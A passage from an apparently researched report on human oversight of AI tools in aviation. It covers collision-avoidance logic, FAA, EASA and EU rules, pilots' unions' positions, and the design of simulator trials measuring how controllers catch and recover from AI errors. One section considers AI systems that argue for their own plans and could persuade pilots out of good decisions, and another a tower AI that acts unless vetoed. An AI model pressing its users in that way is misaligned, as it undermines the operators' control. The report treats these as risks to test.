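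The BFU found that the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. But according to ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the UN's aviation agency, training guidance circulated in 1997 had already told pilots to follow TCAS's advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction.

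The rule is now much clearer. According to *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that they are returning to their clearance. At Überlingen, the report of an advisory came 23 seconds after it was issued. The BFU therefore recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically.

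Obeying the advisory makes sense here because it typically comes only 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, which is less time than the controller in the earlier illustration needed to understand the problem. The two crews also cannot discuss their choices, so each relies on the other to follow the coordinated advice. If only one crew obeys, the result can be worse than if neither had received an advisory.

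The conflict tool differs from TCAS in that its advice usually arrives minutes ahead, the controller may know things that it leaves out, and no second aircraft depends on exact compliance with its proposal. Requiring controllers to accept the tool's proposals would remove their ability to catch its errors and would not bring the benefits of coordination. The rule for collision avoidance also has limits, because TCAS cannot detect aircraft without transponders, gives no advisories close to the ground, and ground-proximity and wind-shear warnings take priority over it.

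### How ACAS X works, and whether it is AI

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, produces its advice differently. Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* traces the method to Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They treated an encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process, a type of decision problem under uncertainty.

Let the state *s* describe the encounter, including the aircraft's relative height, their climb rates and the time until they are close. Let *a* be a possible advisory, including no advisory at all. Engineers set a cost *c*(*s*, *a*), which is very high for a collision and much lower for an unnecessary alert. A probabilistic model gives the chance *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the encounter will be in state *s*′ a moment later, allowing for pilots who respond slowly. The lowest expected cost from state *s* is then:

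*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′)]

Before the system enters service, a computer solves this with dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest, and stores the results in a table. In flight, sensors only estimate the true state, so the system weights the possible states by their probability and selects the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

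In an illustrative case, a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an alert has a penalty of 10. If the risk of collision is 0.5% without an advisory and 0.02% with a climb advisory, the expected penalty is 50 without the advisory and 12 with it, so the system issues the advisory. If the risks are 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected penalties are 5 and 11, so the system stays silent. Comparing expected penalties in this way means ACAS X can reduce unwanted alerts without a separate handwritten rule for every kind of encounter.

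It is defensible to call this AI, because planning under uncertainty is an established branch of AI research. "Machine learning" is a less accurate label, because the core table is computed from a model and costs that engineers specified, not learned from examples paired with right answers. The FAA's descriptions differ. Its AI roadmap refers to machine learning, while the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) presents ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, as an evolutionary enhancement of TCAS. Bianco adds that modern versions compress the table with neural networks, but the verification research cited in the article concerns ACAS Xu, a version for drones.

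Bianco also argues that regulators have already approved an AI-augmented system whose advice overrides controllers. This is true if AI is defined broadly, but advisories took priority over controllers' instructions before ACAS X, and the same rule applies to TCAS, whose logic is handwritten. Regulators gave this authority to a narrow, last-resort function, which is little support for giving similar authority to a tool that plans routes or proposes manoeuvres minutes ahead.

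### When no procedure fits

In 2007, a truck hit a telephone pole and cut communications at the Memphis air traffic control centre, which had about 200 aircraft in its airspace. Edwards and Lee recount that controllers had no local emergency procedure for this and used their own mobile phones. The recovery succeeded, but it depended on equipment that nobody had planned to use.

Organisations cannot write a procedure for every failure, and a very long manual would be little use in an emergency, but they can write some procedures that do not depend on the cause. For example, a crew can safely abandon an approach and go around before they know what has gone wrong. Flight Safety Foundation's *Mechanism of Operational Resilience* (2022) recommends preparing general plans for unexpected problems, such as how to go around from different altitudes. For the conflict tool, a general procedure might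 be to stop new traffic, increase the spacing between aircraft and warn neighbouring sectors. This would help in a storm, a data failure or a case the developers had never considered.

### Learning from anomalies and recoveries

The Memphis controllers' improvisation could help other centres only if someone recorded it and turned it into a plan. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends short debriefings after flights or shifts, and warns that local adaptations can harm the wider system if people do not share them. American Airlines has a team that collects examples of everyday resilience through flight observations, interviews and surveys. In *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management, Resilience, and Learning*, Samu and Kiernan (2025) propose using routine flight data, voluntary reports and observations to improve procedures, training and algorithms. Their position paper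 does not test this idea. They also stress that organisations must use such data to improve safety, not to punish people, since staff who fear punishment have good reason not to report.

For the conflict tool, the process could work as follows:

1. After the traffic has calmed down, the controller marks the odd proposal and adds a short explanation, including what gave the problem away.
2. The software saves its version, mode, inputs and predictions, along with the aircraft's actual tracks.
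3. Engineers and controllers replay the case together to decide whether the proposal was wrong or the controller simply preferred another solution.
4. The organisation warns other controllers if the problem could recur, then changes the procedure, the training or the software.
5. Before an update, engineers test it on the reported cases and on a large set that the old version handled correctly.

The controller's explanation of a successful recovery can give the organisation a new check. If several controllers caught errors by noticing that the predicted track did not change after a pilot asked to deviate, the organisation could teach everyone to look for an unchanged track.

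Controllers' reports will still be incomplete. In the earlier example of the tool with a 1% error rate, a developer who studied only the overrides would miss 600 errors. Retraining the model as if every override were right would also teach it 99 of the controller's mistakes. Engineers therefore also need to replay a random sample of accepted proposals.

Organisations also have to act quickly enough on what they learn. In January 2001, two airliners nearly collided over Japan after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. ICAO recounts that the investigators recommended stronger warnings against manoeuvring contrary to an advisory. Their report is dated 12 July 2002, 11 days after the collision at Überlingen.

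## What do regulators and professional bodies ask for?

After the near-collision over Japan, the investigators could only recommend stronger warnings, whereas regulators can refuse to approve an aircraft system or license a crew that falls short of their rules. But most of what regulators have published on AI so far is advice or proposals. The binding cockpit rules are older and apply to any equipment.

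In the United States, the main binding rule is 14 CFR 25.1302, which covers equipment that airliner crews use in flight. The FAA's AI roadmap and *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) explain how the agency intends to approach new systems, but they create no new duties. In the EU, the AI Act is law, but it applies to aviation mainly through aviation regulations. EASA has proposed detailed AI requirements in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, and its 2024 concept paper offers guidance in the meantime.

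| Document | Status | Design | Training | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1302 | Binding for new airliner designs | Clear information, predictable behaviour, a way to intervene | Assumes trained crews | Not covered |
| AI Act, Articles 4, 13 and 14 | Binding, but mostly indirect in aviation | Outputs that people can interpret and override | Support for staff's AI literacy | Instructions for use, human oversight |
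| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | Explanations, a defined operational domain, no learning in service | Expertise in industry and at authorities | Monitoring in service, controlled updates |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Advisory | Explanations, tolerance of user errors, help after failures | How to respond to the system's own warnings | Sharing of tasks between user and system |
| FAA framework, 2025 | Advisory | Few modes, information for unforeseen conditions | Consistent qualifications, attention to fading skills | Monitoring for conditions the designer missed |

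### The existing American rule and its use for AI

14 CFR 25.1302 applies to equipment regardless of the technology inside it. The manufacturer must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks its intended function involves. Crews must have the controls and information they need for those tasks, in a clear form and in time to use them. Any equipment behaviour that matters to the operation must be predictable and unambiguous, and the crew must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also help crews manage reasonably foreseeable mistakes.

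The rule took effect on 2 July 2013, four days before the Asiana accident. It did not apply to the 777, which the FAA had approved in 1995, but a completely new airliner with a mode like HOLD would have to meet it. EASA has had a very similar rule since 2007.

The requirement to be "predictable" is the hardest for a learned system to meet. When Daedalean's landing system missed the runway at dusk, its engineers could have reproduced the result by feeding the same images to the same network, but the pilots had no such way to anticipate the failure. The FAA framework makes clear that the system must be predictable to the pilot. A manufacturer could therefore restrict a system to conditions in which its behaviour is predictable, provided the crew can recognise when those conditions end.

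The rule does not cover small aircraft, for which Daedalean designed its system, or the tools controllers use. It also assumes that pilots have trained on the equipment but does not specify what they should learn.

The FAA wants manufacturers to introduce AI under existing requirements and to develop new methods only where those prove inadequate. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how this worked for a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude. Collins Aerospace, which makes the network and employs Cofer, chose a low-risk function so that both the company and the FAA could learn from the process. Collins described the network, its operational design domain and its training data to the FAA, and provided test results. The two then agreed on how to show compliance and recorded this in an issue paper, a type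 of document the FAA uses to settle novel questions in a particular project.

Those documents contain much of what pilots would want to know, but they are written to obtain approval, so someone still has to pick out the facts that would change a pilot's actions and put them in the manual.

The 2025 framework addresses the pilot's role more directly. It classifies automation task by task, because one aircraft may automate some tasks more than others.

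| FAA category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

A pilot supervising an automated system needs to recognise in time when it is performing poorly, and take over. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to consider whether pilots will lose thinking skills as well as aircraft-handling skills. It also acknowledges that no current method can determine which knowledge and skills pilots no longer need. An airline that cut training because its automation was reliable would therefore not know what it could safely leave out.

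The framework also comes close to requiring resiliency. Designers should consider what information and controls pilots need to manage any operating conditions, including unforeseen ones, and should work with airlines to identify unforeseen ones that arise in service. The FAA does not explain how to design for them. A sensible start would be to keep basic information, such as airspeed and the actual flight path, visible and independent of the AI, since pilots can use it whatever has gone wrong.

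### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. The instructions for the conflict tool would have to state that its predictions become unreliable when aircraft leave their planned routes.

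Article 14, on human oversight, requires that a system's design enable the people overseeing it to understand its abilities and limits, notice unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. An on-screen reminder may not keep them aware of that bias, since a warning alone was not enough for most of the students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues.

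Neither article applies directly to high-risk AI in the aviation products that EU aviation law covers. The requirements follow a longer route:

1. The AI Act lists requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14.
2. Article 108 obliges the European Commission to take the requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on AI that serves as a safety component.
3. EASA drafts requirements adapted to aviation, beginning with NPA 2025-07.
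4. Aviation authorities check compliance through their existing procedures.

An amendment informally called the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, extended the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the amendment, explains that the aim was to cover all the relevant rule-making powers without disturbing aviation's own system of approval and enforcement.

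This arrangement lets EASA adapt requirements that would otherwise fit aviation badly. Article 14, for example, mentions a stop button or similar way to halt a system in a safe state. An aircraft in flight cannot halt, so aviation needs rules about handing control back to the crew. The disadvantage is that pilots and controllers cannot rely on Article 14 itself to demand an override, so an aviation rule has to provide for one.

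Article 4 deals with AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure a sufficient level, but the 2026 amendment weakened this. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new version an "obligation of means", under which organisations must take appropriate steps but need not achieve a particular result. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* similarly explains that organisations must still promote adequate knowledge but no longer have to ensure a specific level.

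Even where Article 4 applies, it is also a poor substitute for training on a particular tool. A general course on machine learning could count towards AI literacy without teaching a controller that the conflict tool assumes aircraft will follow their planned routes.

### EASA's proposal and guidance

NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, that organisations would have to define each system's operational domain and show that the data represent it. They would also have to choose measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep records that investigators could use. Explanations and human-centred design should ensure that operators understand the system's limits and can intervene safely.

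EASA would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers could retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change.

EASA published the proposal on 10 November 2025, and the comment period closed in March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet published its responses. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025). This proposal will connect the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA intends to amend several regulations, including those on aircrew, controllers' licences and air traffic services. Pilots and controllers will therefore have to wait for the second proposal to see how the rules would change their training.

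The human factors chapter of EASA's 2024 concept paper covers explanations for users, human-AI teaming, styles of interaction, user errors and system failures. EASA asks manufacturers to provide explanations when the user needs them, and to include how reliable the output is. Training should cover what to do when the system's monitors signal that it is outside its operational design domain (ODD) or that its output is uncertain.

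After a failure, the system should present a diagnosis and propose a solution. That would help a controller whose tool has lost its weather data. But a system can't diagnose an error it hasn't detected, so the controller would still depend on independent checks for the silent error in the storm.

EASA's guidance also addresses effects that appear only after months or years of use. Waller's presentation for the agency, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, includes the risk of de-skilling and gaps in competency among the matters to assess. A manufacturer would therefore have a reason to ask, before selling a conflict tool, how controllers will stay able to work without it.

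The concept paper is advisory, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. But a manufacturer seeking approval may still have to meet its objectives, because EASA can turn them into special conditions for an individual project. EASA reports in its roadmap that it has already used the concept papers this way.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, whose human user may be remote or absent.

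When humans are less involved, an operator's knowledge helps only if the operator still has time to use it. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The developer of the conflict tool would have to answer no if the safety plan relied on a controller taking over more aircraft than one person can handle unaided.

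### Does calling AI a tool or a teammate change the requirements?

The FAA framework repeats the roadmap's objection to treating AI as a person and advises against the words "teaming" and "assistant". The roadmap also excludes AI from crew resource management, the practices crew members use to share information and coordinate decisions. The FAA is not entirely consistent, since it calls its own lowest category of automation "assistive".

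EASA's 2024 concept paper called Level 2 "human-AI teaming", while its 2026 announcement of the third issue calls it "human-AI cooperation and collaboration". Cooperation corresponds to Level 2A, where the system helps users achieve their own goals. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) explains that at Level 2B, collaboration, the system can take the initiative and negotiate with users.

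The regulators' different wording makes little practical difference for Level 1 and Level 2A systems. Both regulators want operators to know a system's limits, see what it is doing and be able to intervene, and neither holds the software accountable for the result. The Collins altitude adviser, for example, would need much the same display and manual in Europe as in the United States.

At Level 2B, EASA's concept paper asks for systems that can propose an improved plan, argue for it and respond if the user rejects it. They should also be able to alert users who appear to be making a poor decision under time pressure. The FAA framework has no equivalent requirements. It would not necessarily rule out such functions, since ground-proximity warnings already contradict crews without being described as teammates, but it gives manufacturers no reason to build a system that argues for its own plan.

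A Level 2B system could correct a tired pilot's mistake, but it could also persuade an alert pilot to abandon a good decision. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, fuller explanations barely helped people reject wrong advice. A regulator considering a Level 2B system should therefore ask for evidence that users still reject its bad proposals after hearing its arguments.

The FAA framework advises against calling AI a "teammate" but cites no experiment in which only the vocabulary changed. Its advice is best seen as a precaution, and manufacturers lose very little by avoiding the word in manuals and training. EASA's separate category is still useful to designers, because a system that negotiates creates problems that a simple display does not. Kirwan reports a similar argument, that AI may be just more automation up to Level 2A but not beyond it.

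The two regulators have time to observe simpler systems first. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals of Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035.

### What pilots and controllers want

Pilots' organisations want AI to have no more authority than any other aircraft system. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) represents pilots in Europe, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) represents them worldwide. In their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, they call for AI to present options and never a single fixed outcome. They want pilots to see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in them, then decide which to use, if any.

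A rule against giving crews a single recommendation would suit many planning tools. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September, is meant to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Ryan reports that its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot remains the decision-maker. But the rule would need an exception for collision avoidance, where crews must follow urgent, coordinated advice.

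The organisations also argue persuasively that if nobody knows whether the pilot or the system is liable for a decision, the pilot may choose whatever is easiest to defend afterwards. A controller could similarly accept a doubtful proposal from the conflict tool to avoid having to explain a rejection if something went wrong. ECA and IFALPA want people's control to match their responsibility. The regulators agree that responsibility must be clear, but EASA's Level 2 allows a system to make some decisions under human oversight. ECA told Halldale that it would caution against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work.

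EASA leaves room for such systems because it believes some AI applications could reduce existing risks or bring improvements that conventional methods cannot. It wants the required evidence to increase with the risk and with how much people rely on the system. This approach is more flexible than a general limit on authority, but it depends on regulators judging correctly how much operators will rely on a system in practice.

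The disagreement is sharper over opaque systems. ECA and IFALPA consider a system unsuitable for safety-related use if it is a "black box", meaning that people cannot understand or trace its inputs, processing and decisions. EASA also asks for explanations, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it recognises that full insight into a model's internal logic may not be possible. In that case, it expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

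A strict ban could exclude Daedalean's landing system, because nobody can fully explain why its networks produce a particular estimate, even though a pilot can check the runway outline and the altimeter. EASA's approach seems better where people can verify a system's output independently and in time, and the organisations' position is more convincing where they cannot. Their demand that investigators be able to reconstruct exactly what a person saw is worthwhile in both cases, because meeting it does not require explaining how the network works.

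ECA and IFALPA want training to emphasise critical thinking, decisions under stress, and the continued use of creativity and intuition. They want professionals to challenge AI outputs where necessary, and they oppose campaigns to build trust for its own sake. These aims are reasonable, but their paper does not specify exercises or standards. A licensing rule would need criteria that an instructor can assess, such as whether a trainee rejects bad proposals without rejecting good ones.

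The organisations also want limits on how data from pilots and controllers are used. They ask for collective consent, payment when the data have commercial value, and protection against punitive use. They represent the workforce, so they have an interest in payment, but protection against punishment also matters for safety because airlines need honest reports to discover an AI's errors. The organisations want eye tracking, heart-rate monitoring and brain measurements to be voluntary, so displays that adapt to a pilot's mental load would have to accommodate people who refuse monitoring.

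IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, concentrates on how organisations design and introduce technology. Its guidance, *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), argues that designers and operators should develop new tools together, with the goals of the whole system in mind, rather than automate whatever is possible and leave the rest to people. It says that before introducing a tool, a project should identify which controller competencies the tool will affect, analyse the thinking involved in the work, and test the result.

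IFATCA treats controllers, designers and technology as parts of a joint system. This does not require anyone to think of the software as a colleague, though it may sound like EASA's teaming. IFATCA's position on responsibility is close to the FAA's. IFATCA argues that because people both build and use technology, every failure is ultimately human, and the question is how to divide responsibility among those people.

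If the lawmakers' sources were right about how late some frontline workers heard of the SMART rollout, those workers had no chance to influence the design. Involving controllers early could have revealed practical problems and given the developers a better idea of what to explain. It would also take experienced staff away from managing traffic, which helps explain why organisations are tempted to consult them late.

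### Kirwan's 165 requirements

General principles leave design teams a lot to interpret. Kirwan, a human-factors specialist at Eurocontrol, tried to reduce this work by turning decades of research into 165 detailed requirements. They cover eight areas, from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness to use the system. Their scope is wider than a regulator's because they include staff competence, well-being and organisational practices that can affect whether people detect AI errors.

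Kirwan argues for starting early because aviation has learned many of its human-factors lessons from experience, including accidents. After airlines introduced cockpits with electronic displays and much more automation, there was a series of automation-related accidents. He thinks AI is developing too quickly for the industry to rely on the same slow process.

HAIKU, a European research project, applied the requirements to three of its own prototypes:

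- A cockpit system directs a single pilot's attention to the relevant instruments after a sudden event has startled them.
- Another cockpit system helps a crew choose a new destination when weather or an airport closure prevents them from landing as planned.
- A digital assistant carries out repetitive tasks for a controller who runs an airport tower remotely.

Kirwan concludes that the requirements can work for designs at different stages and levels of autonomy, and that design teams found the approach acceptable. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the prototypes came from the same project as the requirements and were still at a fairly early stage. The teams' acceptance also doesn't show that the requirements help people catch more of a system's errors. Kirwan acknowledges that his historical review, which helped shape the requirements, partly reflects his own experience and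 is somewhat subjective.

The AI Act does not generally ban large language models from safety-critical systems, though he also writes that it currently rules them out because they can invent information. EASA plans to consider these models as a form of hybrid AI. A developer who wanted to build one into a cockpit system would still have to prove it safe, which would be difficult. Designers should therefore check the list against the law before using it to decide which technologies they may consider.

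The remote tower prototype's AI can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them, whereas ECA and IFALPA want a pilot to start any action that AI proposes. A detailed requirement could specify how clearly the screen announces the action and how long the controller has to object, but regulators would still have to decide whether a busy controller's silence should count as approval.

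## How can resiliency be tested before a system enters service?

Regulators could study the remote tower problem by having controllers run a simulated tower with the prototype. The prototype would announce some unsafe actions, and researchers would count how many the controllers vetoed in time. Testing the software and the controllers separately would not provide this number. IDA, a US defence research institute, advised in a 2021 briefing that evaluators of human-machine teams also need to measure the team itself.

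### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what resiliency means in a trial of the conflict tool.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | Seconds from the first visibly wrong prediction to the controller's first check, question or rejection |
| Correct diagnosis | Whether the controller can explain that the tool is still using an old route |
| Depth of the loss | The largest fall below the controller's normal performance |
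| Time to recover | Minutes until performance returns to 90% of normal and stays there |
| Unnecessary interventions | Good proposals rejected, or a working tool switched off |

As in training, a controller could do well on the first four measures by rejecting every proposal, so the fifth is essential. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, found this trade-off in data from people judging art with an AI's help, as those who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

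Liu also gives formulas for the loss. Let *q*(*t*) be performance at time *t* and *q*₀ performance before the fault, so that *p*(*t*) = *q*(*t*)/*q*₀ is the share of normal performance that remains. Then, over an observation period of length *T*:

depth of loss = 1 − the lowest value of *p*(*t*)

average loss = (1/*T*) ∫ [1 − *p*(*t*)] d*t*, counting only the times when *p*(*t*) is below 1

The two can differ, as in this hypothetical comparison over eight minutes.

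| Controller | Share of normal performance in each two-minute period | Depth | Average loss | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 60%, 80%, 100% | 40% | 20% | After six minutes |
| B | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 20% | 20% | No |

Neither formula should replace a count of the times aircraft came too close, because good performance later in the session can't make up for a near-collision.

Liu applied the method to five existing studies with 1,074 participants, none of them in aviation. In one, 100 people each made 30 chess decisions with AI advice. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth decision. This group's share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five decisions, a loss of 70% relative to normal, and recovered only to 33% over the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable fall in quality, so the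 loss came from following bad advice. The AI's sudden drop in accuracy should be easier to notice than the conflict tool's gradual decline in a storm, though the players had only ten decisions to adapt.

A test that measures only outcomes can also miss unsafe instructions. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two prototype AI controllers exercises that the British air traffic company NATS uses to examine trainees. Instructors acting as examiners watched three 30-minute runs by each prototype. In their comments on safety, they reported no loss of separation by either prototype, but they rated both "unsatisfactory" for safety. Some of the prototypes' instructions would have kept aircraft apart only if everything went as predicted, whereas trainees learn to give instructions that remain safe if a pilot responds late or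 the wind changes.

Carvell and colleagues tested AI working alone and left human factors for later. But instructors could grade a controller and a tool together in the same way. A trial would need several graders, because agreement between instructors was good but not perfect. When at least seven instructors scored the same 19 runs, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.59.

### Why awareness scores are not enough

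Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking questions. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes this technique, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), and its three levels of question. A controller might have to report an aircraft's altitude (perception), whether it is in conflict with another (comprehension), and where it will be in five minutes (projection). In a common alternative, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own understanding and the demands on their attention. A confident controller who misunderstands the traffic could therefore score well on SART and badly on SAGAT.

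SAGAT can also show whether training changes awareness. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people supervised simulated ground vehicles before and after one of three randomly assigned training reviews. The researchers paused each session five times to ask the participants questions.

A controller can answer every question on an awareness test correctly and still fail to recover from a fault. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues write in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that pilots need awareness, time to respond and the skill to intervene. If 90% of controllers notice a fault, 80% of those choose a good response and 70% of those carry it out in time, only about half recover (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50). An awareness test would measure little more than whether controllers notice the fault.

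Similarly, in one of the studies that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people better at judging their own performance but did not measurably improve their answers when the AI was wrong. Self-assessment is not the same as situation awareness, but the result is a reason not to assume that better understanding leads to better decisions.

The questions can also alert participants to the fault. A controller who has just been asked how old the weather data is will probably keep checking it. Researchers should therefore use SAGAT in some sessions and measure recovery time in others that run without pauses.

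### A simulator trial, step by step

The trial needs plausible faults. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest questions that help designers find them, such as whether a small change in the input greatly alters the output. They apply the questions to an imaginary runway-scheduling aid. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds examples from air traffic control, including a tool that solves one conflict but creates another. A trial of the conflict tool could include these faults.

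| Question | Fault in the simulator | Position relative to the operational design domain (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Do errors follow a pattern? | The tool overestimates how fast one aircraft type climbs | Inside |
| Do small changes alter the advice? | The proposal keeps switching between a left and a right turn | Inside |
| Does performance fall gradually at the edge? | Predictions drift as the wind approaches its limit | At the edge |
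| Does the stated confidence reflect poor data? | The tool shows high confidence although its weather data is too old | Outside |
| Does the controller know something the tool doesn't? | An aircraft leaves its route, and the tool's solution creates a second conflict | Outside |

Faults inside the operational design domain (ODD) matter because the controller has no reason to expect them and they would not trigger an out-of-domain alert. Larwood and colleagues warn that checking whether an ODD is correct remains an open research problem, so some faults may be wrongly classed as inside or outside it.

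With the faults chosen, the trial could run as follows:

1. **Set the standard.** Before seeing any results, the researchers define acceptable performance, recovery and the length of the observation period.
2. **Assign the briefings.** They randomly divide licensed controllers into two groups. One group receives a list of the tool's limits, and the other also learns that the tool predicts from planned routes.
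3. **Record normal performance.** Each controller works ordinary traffic with the tool functioning properly.
4. **Hide the fault.** It begins at a random time, and some sessions contain no fault. The people grading the session do not know which briefing the controller received.
5. **Run the same traffic without the AI.** Another randomly chosen group handles it with existing equipment.
6. **Score and debrief.** The researchers compare recordings with the standard and ask controllers what they thought was happening.

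Tests should introduce some faults while the controller is busy. Larwood and colleagues based their example on a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed a chance to get an aircraft with a fuel emergency onto the ground sooner.

The group without the AI shows how much of the difficulty comes from the storm itself. Liu analysed a trip-planning study in which people who had received wrong advice gave the right final answer in 21% to 72% of cases, depending on which of six versions of the task they did. Most of that difference was already present in their answers before they saw the advice, so judging by final scores alone would have wrongly attributed the effect of harder tasks to the AI. A project at SERC, a US systems engineering research centre, simulated missions with disruptions and compared the human-machine team with both the operator without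 support and the system without an operator.

Controllers in a pre-service trial have recently been working without the tool, so their manual skills are fresh. Controllers who have relied on the tool for two years may recover less well, and these comparisons cannot remove that bias.

### Separating design, training and procedure

*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) proposes trials that randomly assign one safeguard, such as a procedure for calling in help, then introduce controlled AI errors and record detection and recovery times. If a manufacturer introduces a new display, training course and procedure together, it can't tell which of them improved the result. To separate their effects in one trial, researchers can give each combination of the three to a different group.

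Suppose 160 controllers each face one hidden fault. Half have a display that marks aircraft leaving their routes, half have practised with such errors, and half must compare predicted and actual positions every ten minutes. These halves overlap to cover every combination of the three measures, which creates eight groups of 20. The table gives the hypothetical number of controllers who recover in each group.

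| Display and training | Without the ten-minute check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Old display, standard training | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Old display, extra practice | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| New display, standard training | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| New display, extra practice | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The comparison for each change uses all 160 controllers. With extra practice, 54 of 80 controllers recover, compared with 32 of 80 without it, a gain of 27.5 percentage points. The new display raises the recovery rate by 17.5 points and the check raises it by 15.

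The effects of the changes may also depend on one another. Here the display adds 25 points for controllers with extra practice but only 10 for the rest, perhaps because practice taught them what the marks meant. The 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way for the display's overall effect, and about 30 for the 15-point difference between the two groups. A trial of this size could therefore confirm that practice helps, but not that the display's benefit depends on it.

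### What 60 successful trials can show

Most aviation trials are much smaller, and a manufacturer may be tempted to present a short series without failures as proof. Let *p* be the true chance that a controller fails to recover from a fault. The chance of *n* independent trials without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a perfect series would happen only 5% of the time:

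(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

| Independent trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Recovery from all 60 faults is therefore compatible with controllers failing to recover one time in 20. At that rate, if the tool produced 200 such faults a year across a country, controllers would fail to recover from ten of them. A single failure among the 60 would raise the bound to about 8%. The bound applies only to the kinds of fault, traffic and controller that the trial sampled.

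Testing ten crews six times each provides less information than testing 60 crews once, because a crew that works well together will tend to succeed repeatedly. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per crew and *r* is the correlation between one crew's results. With six trials per crew and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 trials are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5% to about 16%. If no crew fails, researchers can't estimate the correlation from the data and have to assume a value.

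Repeated tests also lose the element of surprise, because a crew that has met one hidden fault will look for another. Liu allowed for repeated decisions by the same person when calculating uncertainty, but no statistical correction can undo what a crew has learned. The main result should therefore come from the first fault each crew meets, and later faults can show how quickly crews learn.

### Measuring recovery in drone teams

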